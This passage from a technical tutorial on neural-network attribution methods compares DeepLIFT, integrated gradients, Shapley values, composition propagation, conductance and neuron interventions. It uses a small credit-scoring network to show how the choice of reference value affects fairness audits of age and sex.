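Age now contributes +0.020, whereas the basic rule of relevance propagation gave it −0.132. Most of the change comes from the second hidden neuron, because DeepLIFT subtracts the 0.5 that the neuron would output anyway before dividing by its small net input. This lowers the ratio from about 7.4 to 0.25. If the net input is very close to its reference, the ratio approaches the slope of the sigmoid, so the contributions do not become extremely large as the relevances did.

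Subtracting the reference also removes the biases, because a bias is the same in both runs. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a ReLU neuron that has a bias of −10, so its output stays at zero until its input exceeds 10. Just above that point, gradient times input assigns slightly more than 10 to the input and −10 to the bias, although the output is barely above zero. DeepLIFT assigns the input the small amount by which the output rose.

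### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients, starts from the gradient but does not rely on its value at a single point. The method moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has moved:

contribution of feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα.

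Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The contributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Relevance propagation has a similar property called conservation, but its contributions add up to the whole score f(x) instead of a difference between two scores.

The plain gradient fails on the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the function levels off at an input of 1, then with a reference of 0 and an actual input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole rise.

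In the credit network, the gradient with respect to age falls from 0.043 at the reference to 0.033 at the applicant, and averages 0.0397 along the straight line between them. Half of that average is 0.0198, the same as DeepLIFT's figure. The two match exactly because the network has only one hidden layer, so each neuron's net input changes at a constant rate along the line and the average slope of its sigmoid equals the rescale multiplier. In deeper networks, the two methods generally give different results.

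Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends 20 to 300 points, and more if the contributions do not add up to the difference in output. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is the profit they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the employees could arrive.

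For a network, the features take the place of the employees. All features start at their reference values and switch to the applicant's values one at a time. Two features can switch in only two orders.

| Order | Added by age | Added by income |
|---|---|---|
| Age first, then income | 0.0212 | 0.0920 |
| Income first, then age | 0.0184 | 0.0948 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.0198 | 0.0934 |

Age adds slightly less when income is already included, because the higher income has pushed the third hidden neuron towards the flat part of its sigmoid. The Shapley values add up to 0.113 and agree with the other two methods to four decimal places.

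The calculation uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any kind of model. However, the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million with 20 features, so software usually estimates the average from a sample. Most of these combinations also describe artificial people, with some values from the applicant and the rest from the reference.

### Where the methods disagree

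The close agreement in the credit network comes from its nearly straight sigmoids. Suppose instead that a lender's score is the lower of two ratings, one for age and one for income. An applicant has an age rating of 3 and an income rating of 1, and the reference has 0 for both. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* finds that, for the same function, integrated gradients attribute the whole score to the lower rating, here income, while Shapley values attribute half to each. Shrikumar and colleagues show that the rescale rule also attributes the whole score to the lower rating.

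Two of the three methods give this applicant's age a contribution of zero, even though the score would fall from 1 to 0 if the age rating fell to 0. On the straight path, both ratings rise together and the income rating is always lower, so a small change in the age rating never changes the score. A different reference would reveal the effect of age. If the reference had an age rating of 0 and the same income rating of 1, all three methods would give age the full contribution of 1.

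Something similar happened in a network that Shrikumar and colleagues trained on simulated DNA sequences to recognise, among other things, those containing two particular patterns together. Integrated gradients and the rescale rule sometimes missed the relevance of one of the patterns. Applying a second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, to the fully connected layer corrected the problem. RevealCancel handles positive and negative changes to a neuron separately and averages over the order in which they are added, much as Shapley values do.

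Unlike the other two methods, DeepLIFT can also give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes two small networks that return the same output for every input but subtract a constant at different points. For the same input and reference, DeepLIFT credits the two features with 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and with 2 and −1 in the other. Relevance propagation has the same defect. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 in both, since they depend only on the function. An auditor who wants to know which routes through a network carried an effect may have reason to accept this dependence on the network's structure, but it is a source of error for someone who only wants to know how the score responds to age.

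Combining attribution methods can lose their guarantees. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP as an extension of DeepLIFT from a single reference value to a distribution of them. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that applying Shapley values layer by layer makes the result depend on how the network is arranged. For example, if three features all have the value 1 and the output is their product, Shapley values against a reference of zero give each feature a third. A layer-wise version gives a half to the feature the network multiplies last and a quarter to each of the others.

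Authors often defend integrated gradients and Shapley values by proving that each is the only method with certain desirable properties. The original proof for integrated gradients was flawed. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples, and gives four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. Such theorems assume the reference has already been chosen, but that choice can matter more than the choice of method.

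### How the reference can reverse the sign

Suppose the applicant's income is 0.8 and the reference differs from the applicant only in age. The score is 0.495 at age 0, 0.513 at the applicant's age of 0.5 and 0.519 at age 0.7. The contribution of age is therefore +0.018 against a reference age of 0, but −0.006 against 0.7. The applicant's age would appear to help in the first case and hurt in the second, although the model and the applicant are the same.

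Both are correct. The score rises with age over this whole range, so the sign shows only whether the applicant is older or younger than the reference. The statement "Age contributed +0.018" is incomplete without the age used for comparison.

When the reference differs from the input in a single feature, completeness requires DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Shapley values to give that feature the whole difference in output, which is the result of the flip test. DeepLIFT can also show where the effect passed through the network. Of the +0.018, about −0.001 came through the first hidden neuron, −0.007 through the second and +0.027 through the third.

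If the reference has the same age as the applicant, the contribution of age is zero, however strongly the model uses it. For a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference that matches the applicant on everything unchangeable, because the applicant can get a high-school diploma but cannot become younger. This choice is sensible for advising the applicant, but in a fairness audit it would always make age and sex appear irrelevant.

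### Choosing a reference for a protected attribute

The lender described earlier computes its score as 0.6 × income − 0.3 × woman, where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. In this example, half of the applicants are women. A second lender's network replaces the last term with −0.3 × ReLU(2 × woman − 1). The ReLU gives 0 for a man and 1 for a woman, so the two lenders give every applicant the same score. Their scores would differ for values of "woman" between 0 and 1, but no applicant has such a value.

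| Reference for sex | What the contribution compares | First lender: woman, man | Second lender: woman, man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The applicant with the group coded as 0 | −0.30, 0 | −0.30, 0 |
| Population mean (0.5) | The applicant with someone recorded as half a woman | −0.15, +0.15 | −0.30, 0 |
| The other group's value | The applicant with the same applicant recorded as the other sex | −0.30, +0.30 | −0.30, +0.30 |
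| A sample of real applicants | The applicant with the existing mix of men and women | −0.15, +0.15 | −0.15, +0.15 |

Zero is a common default, but as in relevance propagation, the result then depends on which group the data file codes as 0. The population mean removes this dependence. With the mean, however, the results in the second lender's column change even though no applicant's score does. Chen and colleagues object that the mean of a gender column is "half female and half male", a value that never occurs in the data. The model's output at that value depends on how training happened to interpolate between 0 and 1, so it doesn't show how the lender treats anybody. The problem is worse for an attribute such as ethnicity. If the file numbers the groups from 1 to 5, the average of groups 1 and 5 may be group 3.

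Using the other group's value as the reference shows whether the score would change if the record gave a different sex, which is what people most often want to know. The result doesn't depend on how sex is coded or on how many women applied. With more than two groups there is no single "other" value, so an auditor needs a separate result for each comparison.

Suppose a woman with an income of 0.8 asks why she scored 0.18 when a particular man with an income of 0.9 scored 0.54. His values are then the reference for every input. The model is a simple sum, so all three methods attribute −0.30 of the −0.36 difference to sex and −0.06 to income.

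Using a sample of real applicants as references extends this to many comparisons. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that the Shapley values for several references are the average of the Shapley values for each one. Chen and colleagues favour distributions of references because they avoid the arbitrary choice of a single one, but the sample must still be chosen. They note that comparing an older man with other older men answers a different scientific question from comparing him with everyone. The comparison with older men also reduces the contribution of his sex to zero, because every reference shares it. The contributions depend on the proportion of men and women in the sample, as they did when the column was standardised in the data file.

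Averaging can also hide an effect. Suppose half of the reference applicants have an age of 0 and half an age of 1, and all have the same income as the applicant, 0.8. In the credit network, age contributes +0.018 when the applicant is compared with the younger half and −0.014 when compared with the older half. The average is about +0.002, so age looks almost irrelevant for an applicant in the middle of the age range. Reporting the separate comparisons, or at least their spread, would avoid this.

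These samples can pair one person's age with another person's work history, because the replacement values are drawn without regard to the features that stay in place. Conditional Shapley values use only replacement values that fit the remaining features. This lets a feature receive credit for what it reveals about other features, which introduces the problem of proxies.

### Whether "no gender" can serve as a reference

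People often explain a reference as the absence of a feature. This is reasonable for some inputs. For example, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses a black image as the reference for object recognition, because it contains no objects. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* that tables of personal data rarely offer an equivalent.

No single code works well as a reference value for gender. If one column encodes gender as 0 or 1, then 0 stands for one of the sexes and 0.5 matches no applicant. With separate columns for men and women, setting both to 0 produces an input that may never have appeared in the network's training data. Some forms offer "not stated", which is a real value, but the network learns its response to it from the people who chose it, and they may differ from other applicants in many ways. The resulting score is also for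 someone who declined to answer rather than someone without a gender. The reference could meaningfully be an applicant whose gender the lender does not know, but this describes the lender's information, and averaging over real values represents it better than any single code does.

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues that researchers have neglected the choice of reference and proposes one for which the model's output is neutral. For the lender who approves scores above 0.5, a neutral reference would be an applicant who scores exactly 0.5.

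The credit network gives many applicants a neutral output. One has an age of 0 and an income of about 0.84, and another has an age of 1 and an income of about 0.54. The Shapley value of our applicant's age is +0.018 relative to the first and −0.015 relative to the second. Requiring the reference applicant to have a neutral output therefore doesn't determine even the sign of age's contribution. An auditor still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, and can't derive that choice from the network's properties.

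The choice of reference value also affects how people judge explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. The cases came from credit, income, health and fraud data, and the models were logistic regressions and decision trees, not neural networks. With a reference of zero, the odds that a reviewer called an explanation clear were 43% below average. With the mean as the reference, the odds of greater confidence were about 49% higher than with no explanation. No version reliably improved the accuracy of decisions, so a reader's confidence is poor evidence of a good reference.

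### Why a gradient can miss a flip

Some fairness measures avoid choosing a reference by using only the gradient at the applicant's own values. Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, define prediction sensitivity as the absolute value of the partial derivative of the prediction with respect to the protected attribute, |∂f/∂a|. Standard software can compute this sensitivity for every prediction, and they suggest monitoring it and raising an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

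They tried this on Adult, a set of census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their network had two hidden layers and predicted a high income for women about half as often as for men. When they discarded the predictions most sensitive to gender, the disparity between men and women shrank among the rest, and it shrank further as they lowered the threshold. They treat the result as preliminary because it comes from one network and one dataset. Because it concerns group averages, it also cannot establish that the derivative matches the effect of flipping gender for any individual.

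For a binary attribute, the derivative can differ greatly from the effect of a flip. The derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, such as moving a man's recorded value from 0 to 0.01, whereas a flip changes it from 0 to 1. The first lender's model is linear, so the derivative and the flip both give 0.30. The second lender's network is flat around 0, so a man's prediction sensitivity is zero even though a flip would lower his score by 0.30. For a woman, the prediction sensitivity is 0.60, twice the effect of the flip.

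Prediction sensitivity can fail for both groups at once. If a steep sigmoid, σ(20 × woman − 10), replaces the ReLU, real applicants' scores hardly change, but the function is nearly flat at both 0 and 1 and rises steeply in between. Prediction sensitivity is then about 0.0003 for men and women alike, although flipping the attribute still changes the score by 0.30. A monitor that relies on it would flag no applicants. Integrated gradients from one group's value to the other's would recover the whole 0.30, because the path crosses the steep part.

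Maughan and Near acknowledge that the measure describes only one point, and they assume that most networks are smooth enough for this not to matter much. But smoothness near the applicant is not enough for a binary attribute. The steep sigmoid is very smooth around both 0 and 1. The network would have to be close to linear all the way between the two values, and training does not particularly encourage this because the data contain no applicants there.

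Maughan and Near also warn that prediction sensitivity ignores correlated features and that its values are not comparable between networks. A flip test also ignores correlated features, but its result is an actual difference between two scores. The test takes one extra forward pass, which is about as little work as computing the gradient, so prediction sensitivity saves almost no computation when the attribute is binary. The derivative is better suited to age, because an applicant can be slightly older.

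## Following a protected attribute through the hidden layers

An attribution gives the influence of age on a score as one number, even if age raises the score through some hidden neurons and lowers it through others. Repairing the network, or finding where it combines age with other features, requires figures for each neuron. Researchers either calculate a neuron's role from the weights and activations of an ordinary forward pass, or change the neuron and record how the output changes.

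### Forward Composition Propagation

Forward Composition Propagation starts at the inputs, whereas relevance propagation starts at the output and works backward. Grau and colleagues illustrate the forward method with the two-input example network. The method describes each neuron by a composition vector, which contains one number for each input feature. A feature excites the neuron if its number is positive and inhibits it if the number is negative. The size of the number gives the strength of the effect relative to the other features.

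Each input begins with a 1 for its own feature and a 0 for every other, so age has the composition (1, 0) and income has (0, 1). Stacked together, these vectors form an identity matrix. For each neuron j in the next layer, the method computes a raw value for every feature k:

rⱼₖ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ × |aᵢ| × cᵢₖ.

Here i runs over the neurons that feed j, |aᵢ| is the size of neuron i's activation without its sign, and cᵢₖ is the number for feature k in neuron i's composition. The method then normalises the raw values by dividing each one by the sum of their sizes:

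cⱼₖ = rⱼₖ / Σᵥ |rⱼᵥ|.

The numbers in a composition therefore lie between −1 and 1, and their absolute values add up to 1. The same two steps produce the compositions of each later layer, up to the output.

In the credit network, the third hidden neuron has raw values of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for age and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for income. Dividing both by their sum, 0.88, gives the composition (0.45, 0.55). The method carries the hidden neurons' compositions to the output by multiplying each one by its neuron's activation and outgoing weight.

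| Hidden neuron | Raw values (age, income) | Composition (age, income) | Passed to output: age | Passed to output: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.005, 0.32 | −0.02, 0.98 | −0.006 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.15, −0.08 | 0.65, −0.35 | −0.067 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.48 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.096 | 0.116 |
| Total | | | 0.023 | 0.550 |

Normalising the totals gives the output a composition of 0.04 for age and 0.96 for income.

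### Why compositions differ from other attributions

For the same applicant and score, leave-one-out sets one input to zero, keeps the other, and records the change in the score.

| Method | Age | Income | Constraint on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic relevance rule | −0.132 | 0.645 | Adds up to the score, 0.513 |
| Shapley values, reference of zero | 0.020 | 0.093 | Adds up to the change in score, 0.113 |
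| Leave-one-out | 0.018 | 0.092 | None |
| Forward Composition Propagation | 0.04 | 0.96 | Sizes add up to 1 |

Unlike the basic relevance rule, the composition gives age the correct sign. Both methods weight each hidden neuron by its activation times its outgoing weight, but they split the result among the inputs differently. At the second hidden neuron, relevance propagation divides by the small net input and gives age a share of 214%, while the composition divides by the sum of the absolute contributions, 0.23, and gives age 65%. This reduces the amount against age at that neuron from 0.222 to 0.067, which is less than the 0.096 in its favour at the third.

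However, the composition greatly understates age's share. Age accounts for about 17% of the combined leave-one-out effects but only 4% of the composition. The main cause is again the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. The method attributes that constant to the features. Counting only the part of each activation above 0.5 would raise age's composition to 0.22.

Even the sign of age's composition in the output can be wrong. Suppose the weights into the second hidden neuron were a thousand times smaller and its outgoing weight were −0.3 instead of −0.2. The neuron would then be practically constant, and setting age to zero would lower the score by 0.026. Normalisation would remove the change in the incoming weights, because 0.00015 and −0.00008 have the same proportions as 0.15 and −0.08. The neuron would still count as 65% age, and age's composition in the output would be −0.01,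 although age raises the score.

Normalisation also makes it hard to compare compositions between neurons. The original example has a second output, whose composition is 0.53 for age and −0.47 for income. The figure for age is about 13 times as large as in the first output, but setting age to zero changes the second score by 0.040, only about twice as much as it changes the first score. A large composition may mean only that the other features mattered little.

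Bias terms cause a further problem because the method leaves them out of the composition but uses activations that include them. If a ReLU neuron receives 0.4 from age, 0.48 from income and 10 from its bias, its activation is 10.88, and the method attributes 45% of this to age. Age would then appear to contribute far more to the next layer than it did. Grau and colleagues advise keeping biases small during training, but an auditor who receives a finished network can't do this.

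The absolute values can also mislead when age is standardised. An applicant younger than average then has a negative value, and the formula discards the minus sign. For that applicant, a positive composition means that greater age would excite the neuron, not that the applicant's own age did so. Grau and colleagues avoided this problem for numeric features by scaling them to between 0 and 1.

### The German Credit test

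Grau and colleagues tested their method on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. They chose age and gender as the protected attributes, keeping only gender from a column that combined it with marital status. Their networks had two hidden layers and separate outputs for good and bad credit risks. These networks classified 78.5% of the test applicants correctly, compared with the 70% achieved by labeling everyone a good risk.

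Previous studies had found that the data favour men and older applicants, and Grau and colleagues treated this pattern as the ground truth. For age, they correlated applicants' ages with the composition values for age, using the good-credit output for applicants predicted to be good risks and the bad-credit output for the rest. For gender, they compared the output that had the larger composition value for gender with the network's prediction. They measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

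| Activation function | Age, good credit (correlation) | Age, bad credit (correlation) | Gender (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 0.71 | −0.91 | 0.49 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.66 | −0.83 | 0.40 |
| Sigmoid | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.09 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0.75 | −0.88 | 0.38 |

ELU and leaky ReLU are variants of ReLU that let some negative signal through. Grau and colleagues conclude that the compositions agree with the ground truth, which confirms that the method is suitable.

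This conclusion does not follow, because the ground truth describes the loan records, not the networks. A network trained on records that favour older people may rely on age, on proxies such as length of employment, or hardly on either. Validating an explanation of what a network computed requires a network whose computation is known, or at least a flip test on the same network.

The correlation for age is also partly built into the formula. In the first layer, the raw value for age is a weight multiplied by the applicant's age, so it rises or falls with age whatever the size of the weight. For example, a lender's model might be 0.6 × income + 0.001 × age. Among applicants with the same income, the composition value for age has a correlation of almost exactly 1 with age, although age barely affects the score. The correlation would be negative if the model favoured younger people, so its sign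 is informative. Its size is very little guide to how much age matters, so the sigmoid network's 0.95 is not evidence that this network relied on age more than the others, or that the method worked better on it.

The results for gender are even harder to interpret. In the sigmoid network, the compositions pointed to good credit for every man and bad credit for every woman, while the network's predictions mostly followed other features. Grau and colleagues reasonably explain the kappa of 0.09 this way. But they also take the higher values as support for the method, so it is unclear what result would have counted against it. The compositions and predictions could agree even if gender had no strong role, because the activations in the formula depend on all 20 features. The kappa for a feature the network barely uses would have been a helpful comparison.

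The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the widely used German Credit data, warns that the original's coding information contains severe errors. The records date from 1973 to 1975. A "ground truth" about gender based on the old codes may not even describe the applicants correctly.

Grau and colleagues then compared their method with relevance propagation and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, on a ReLU network. They averaged the sizes of the attributions over all applicants, and all three methods ranked gender above age. With only two features, three random rankings would agree a quarter of the time. All three methods also depend on how the inputs are coded. If gender is 0 or 1 and age runs from 0 for the youngest applicant to 1 for the oldest, most applicants' ages are fractions, so any attribution that multiplies by the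 input tends to favour gender.

Their last test covered eight other datasets, with 11 to 202 features and between 194 and 200,000 records. They ranked the features by average composition, replaced them one after another with their means, and measured how the network's performance changed. It fell on all eight datasets, more slowly where many features were redundant. This is better evidence than the correlations because it uses the network's actual responses. However, performance would eventually fall in any order, and the curves compare three activation functions rather than comparing the method's ranking with a random one. The test also covers only the final ranking of features, not the compositions of the hidden neurons, which are the method's main novelty.

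### Conductance

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) extended integrated gradients to hidden neurons with a measure called conductance, the part of a feature's attribution that flows through a given neuron. Conductance already provided the link between hidden neurons and input features that Grau and colleagues say relevance propagation and DeepLIFT cannot provide.

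By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient that integrated gradients average between the reference x′ and the input x is a sum over the neurons of a hidden layer, and each term of the sum is the effect of the feature on one neuron times the effect of that neuron on the output. Conductance keeps the term for a single neuron y:

conductance of y for feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα,

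with both slopes taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Summing over the features gives the neuron's total conductance. Summing the total conductances over any one layer gives the whole difference in output, f(x) − f(x′), so the measure satisfies a form of conservation.

With a reference of zero, the credit network gives these results. The last column shows internal influence, a rival measure.

| Hidden neuron | Conductance for age | Total conductance | Internal influence |
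|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0009 | 0.0547 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.0075 | −0.0035 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.0282 | 0.0620 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.0198 | 0.1132 | |

The conductances for age match DeepLIFT's figures because there is only one hidden layer. They also show that the second hidden neuron has little effect, reducing age's contribution by 0.0075, compared with 0.067 in the composition calculation. Conductance counts only changes from the reference, so the sigmoid's constant 0.5 and any biases drop out. However, the user has to choose a reference, and that choice affects the results for a protected attribute.

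Conductance was slow to compute at first. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved that total conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path its activations follow. This made a fast implementation possible. They found that DeepLIFT was even faster and performed well in their experiments, though it lacks the same theoretical properties.

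### Internal influence

Internal influence comes from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. The user makes three choices. A "slice" cuts the network at some layer, so that the output becomes a function g of that layer's activations z. A "quantity of interest" is the output to explain, which can be a difference between two scores. A "distribution of interest" P is the set of inputs to average over. The influence of neuron j is then the average slope of the output with respect to that neuron:

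influence of j = ∫ (∂g/∂zⱼ) P(x) dx.

For the table above, the distribution is the straight line between the reference and the applicant. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so the slope for each neuron is its outgoing weight. Internal influence ranks the first hidden neuron highest, while conductance ranks the third neuron highest. They differ because internal influence measures sensitivity and conductance measures contribution, the same distinction as one layer earlier. A small change to the first neuron's activation would affect the score most, but the third neuron's activation moved much further from its reference value.

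Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence can have the wrong sign. In their example, a neuron outputs −x and the network returns this value unchanged. When x rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, but the neuron's influence is +1. This value correctly measures how the output responds to the neuron, though it would be wrong as a measure of what the neuron contributed.

Experiments by Dhamdhere and colleagues favour conductance for the former purpose. They used an image classifier with 5,484 convolutional filters and removed filters one at a time for 100 photographs. The fall in the score correlated at 0.79 with conductance, 0.49 with internal influence and 0.07 with the filter's activation. The activation multiplied by the gradient had the highest correlation, 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result, arguing that the test favours that measure because removing one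 filter at a time closely resembles taking a gradient. When they removed filters in order of conductance, the predicted class changed after an average of 3.7 filters. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only five of the 100 photographs.

Internal influence lets the analyst choose which output to explain and which inputs to average over. Leino and colleagues measured the influence of neurons on the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", and the most influential neuron responded to the car's hard top. They also averaged influence over all images of a class, kept only the neurons with the most influence on that class, and matched the full network's performance on it with as few as 1% of the layer's neurons. An auditor could make the same kinds of choices to find which neurons most affect approval among women and which among men. These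 influences would still be slopes, which can miss the effect of flipping a binary attribute.

### Concept relevance propagation

In image networks, a protected attribute has no input of its own, but a filter that responds to long hair or a beard may carry it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) adapts relevance propagation to examine one such filter at a time. The backward pass runs as usual down to a chosen layer, where it sets the relevance of every neuron outside the chosen filter to zero. It then propagates the remaining relevance to the pixels, producing a heatmap for that filter alone.

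In the credit network, choosing one hidden neuron returns that neuron's row of the ordinary relevance calculation. The method therefore has the same weaknesses as the propagation rule it uses, including the second neuron's inflated shares.

A heatmap shows where in an image a filter responded, but not what it responded to. To find out, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which the filter had the most relevance for a prediction. The usual practice is to collect those in which it was most active, but an active filter may not affect the output. People then look at the images and name the filter.

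One example with a protected attribute is a network that classifies faces as male or female with a test accuracy of 93.6%. It correctly classified one woman as female, but the heatmap showed negative relevance around the collar of her yellow top. Someone who saw only the heatmap might have blamed the colour. The most relevant images for two of the filters involved showed shirt collars, often with ties, which the network had apparently learned to treat as male. In another case, one of the male researchers put on a long blonde hairpiece and the network classified him as female. Filters for beards counted against that result, but filters for long hair and "female eyes" outweighed them.

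Achtibat and colleagues describe this as a brief excursion into fairness, and two photographs are not enough to establish a systematic bias. They did not remove the collar and run the network again, so the collar's relevance remains a hypothesis about its effect on the prediction. Because this network predicts gender, the example shows which features stand for gender in it, but not whether a hiring model with the same filters would use them to choose candidates.

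The method helped people recognise a known flaw. Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier to use a black border around its images and another to ignore it, then asked groups of 25 people whether the border had affected predictions. With the new explanations, participants recognised an effect 89% of the time and its absence 73% of the time. With integrated gradients, the figures were 54% and 50%, about the same as guessing, yet this group was the most confident. However, all the participants knew to look for the border, while an auditor seldom knows in advance which filters or features are proxies for gender.

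In another experiment, Achtibat and colleagues used attribution to find filters that responded to a watermark in a photograph of a safe, then set the 20 most relevant ones to zero in turn. The classifier's confidence changed, but the watermark was not decisive. One of the filters also helped to recognise a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs, so deleting it permanently could have harmed other predictions.

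### Changing neurons to change the treatment of a group

Switching off a neuron to make a model fairer can reverse the effect of a protected attribute or increase it. In the credit network, raising age from 0 to 1 increases the score by 0.033 for an applicant with an income of 0.8. If we hold the third hidden neuron constant, the same change in age lowers the score by 0.017. The effect is about half as large, but younger applicants now score higher. Holding the second neuron constant instead increases the effect of age to 0.048, because that neuron partly cancelled the effect of the third. Each hidden neuron also carries information about income, so holding any of them constant removes legitimate information too.

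*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) presents DICE, a tool that carries out such interventions systematically. It searches for applicants whom a network treats very differently depending on their protected attributes. For each one, it extends the flip test to several attributes at once. It keeps the other features fixed, runs the network with every combination of sex, race and age group, and clusters predictions that are nearly equal. DICE measures discrimination as log₂ k bits, where k is the number of clusters. A single cluster, or 0 bits, means that the protected attributes made no difference.

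DICE then finds the layer where differences between the protected groups grow most sharply, and forces each neuron in that layer on or off for every applicant. It considers only settings that keep the network's accuracy within five percentage points of the original. A neuron's score is the average number of clusters with the neuron on minus the average number with it off.

Monjezi and colleagues applied DICE to ten networks with six layers each. The table shows the average number of clusters for three of them before and after changing the single most promising neuron.

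| Data | Clusters before | Neuron forced off | Neuron forced on | Accuracy: before, off, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 22.7 | 18.2 | 18.7 | 88.2%, 85.0%, 85.0% |
| German Credit | 5.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 100%, 99.2%, 95.6% |
| Student performance | 6.4 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 100%, 97.0%, 98.0% |

Changing one neuron can therefore make a considerable difference. In the student network it removed 64% of the clusters, but in the other two networks most of the dependence on protected attributes survived. These results show how a network behaves when it is changed, which attribution alone cannot establish. The accuracy of 100% on German Credit, where Grau and colleagues reached 78.5%, suggests that the network had memorised its records or that the figure includes training data, so the loss of accuracy for new applicants could be different.

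The score that DICE uses to select neurons can overlook a neuron that carries the protected attribute. It compares the attribute's effect when the neuron is forced on with its effect when the neuron is forced off, but a neuron held at either value carries no information about the attribute. In the credit network, age has the same effect on the output whichever value we choose, so the difference is zero for all three hidden neurons, including the one through which most of the effect passes. In a deeper network the choice does matter, because it changes how later neurons respond, but the score can still miss a neuron that carries the attribute. Comparing each intervention with the unaltered network would be a more direct test.

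Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their altered applicants may be unrealistic, which would lead them to overstate discrimination, and that their search can miss cases. They also suggest that a defect at the input layer indicates bias in the training data. This seems doubtful, since a network that learns a bias from its data stores it in the weights of every layer.

Attribution can help to choose which neurons to change. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) uses Shapley values to divide a network's performance among its filters, and applies this method to a gender classifier that was less accurate for women, especially Black women. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised accuracy on a benchmark of faces from 84.9% to 88.7%. Removing far fewer filters, chosen by Shapley value, raised it to 91.7%. This advantage is unsurprising, because Shapley values measure the effect of removing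 filters, which is what the test does.

*FairNeuron* (Gao, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) retrains the network instead of fixing neurons at constants. For each training example, it works back from the output and keeps the connections where activation times weight is largest, much as relevance propagation would. It labels rarely used paths as biased and retrains on the examples that use them, randomly switching off neurons, which is meant to make the network draw on more features. It doesn't use the protected attribute to select the paths, so a path it labels as biased may equally belong to an applicant with an unusual job.

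On COMPAS, a set of records about defendants' risk of reoffending, the gap in favourable predictions between racial groups fell from 34 percentage points to about 1. When Gao and colleagues selected the same number of examples at random, the gap was still 32 points, so selecting examples by rarity helped on those data. On German Credit, the gap between men and women fell only from 4.8 to 4.7 points. They attribute this to the size of the dataset, of which they used only 600 records.

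## Relevance propagation in transformers

The main propagation rules divide relevance along connections whose weights are the same for every input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use weights that they compute anew for each input. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention layers then pass information between tokens. They compute three more lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives an attention score. The softmax function turns a token's scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values.

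For a token with query q that reads from tokens with keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, the steps are:

- attention score: sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d, where d is the length of a key
- attention weight: pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)
- output: o = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

### Where the earlier rules break down

The basic rule is designed for an activation multiplied by a fixed weight. In attention, however, both factors of pᵢvᵢ depend on the input, as do both factors of q · kᵢ. Gradient times input, which equals the basic rule on a ReLU network, counts such a product twice. For example, the gradient of 3 × 4 is 4 with respect to the first number and 3 with respect to the second, so each number gets 12 and the total is 24, twice the output of 12.

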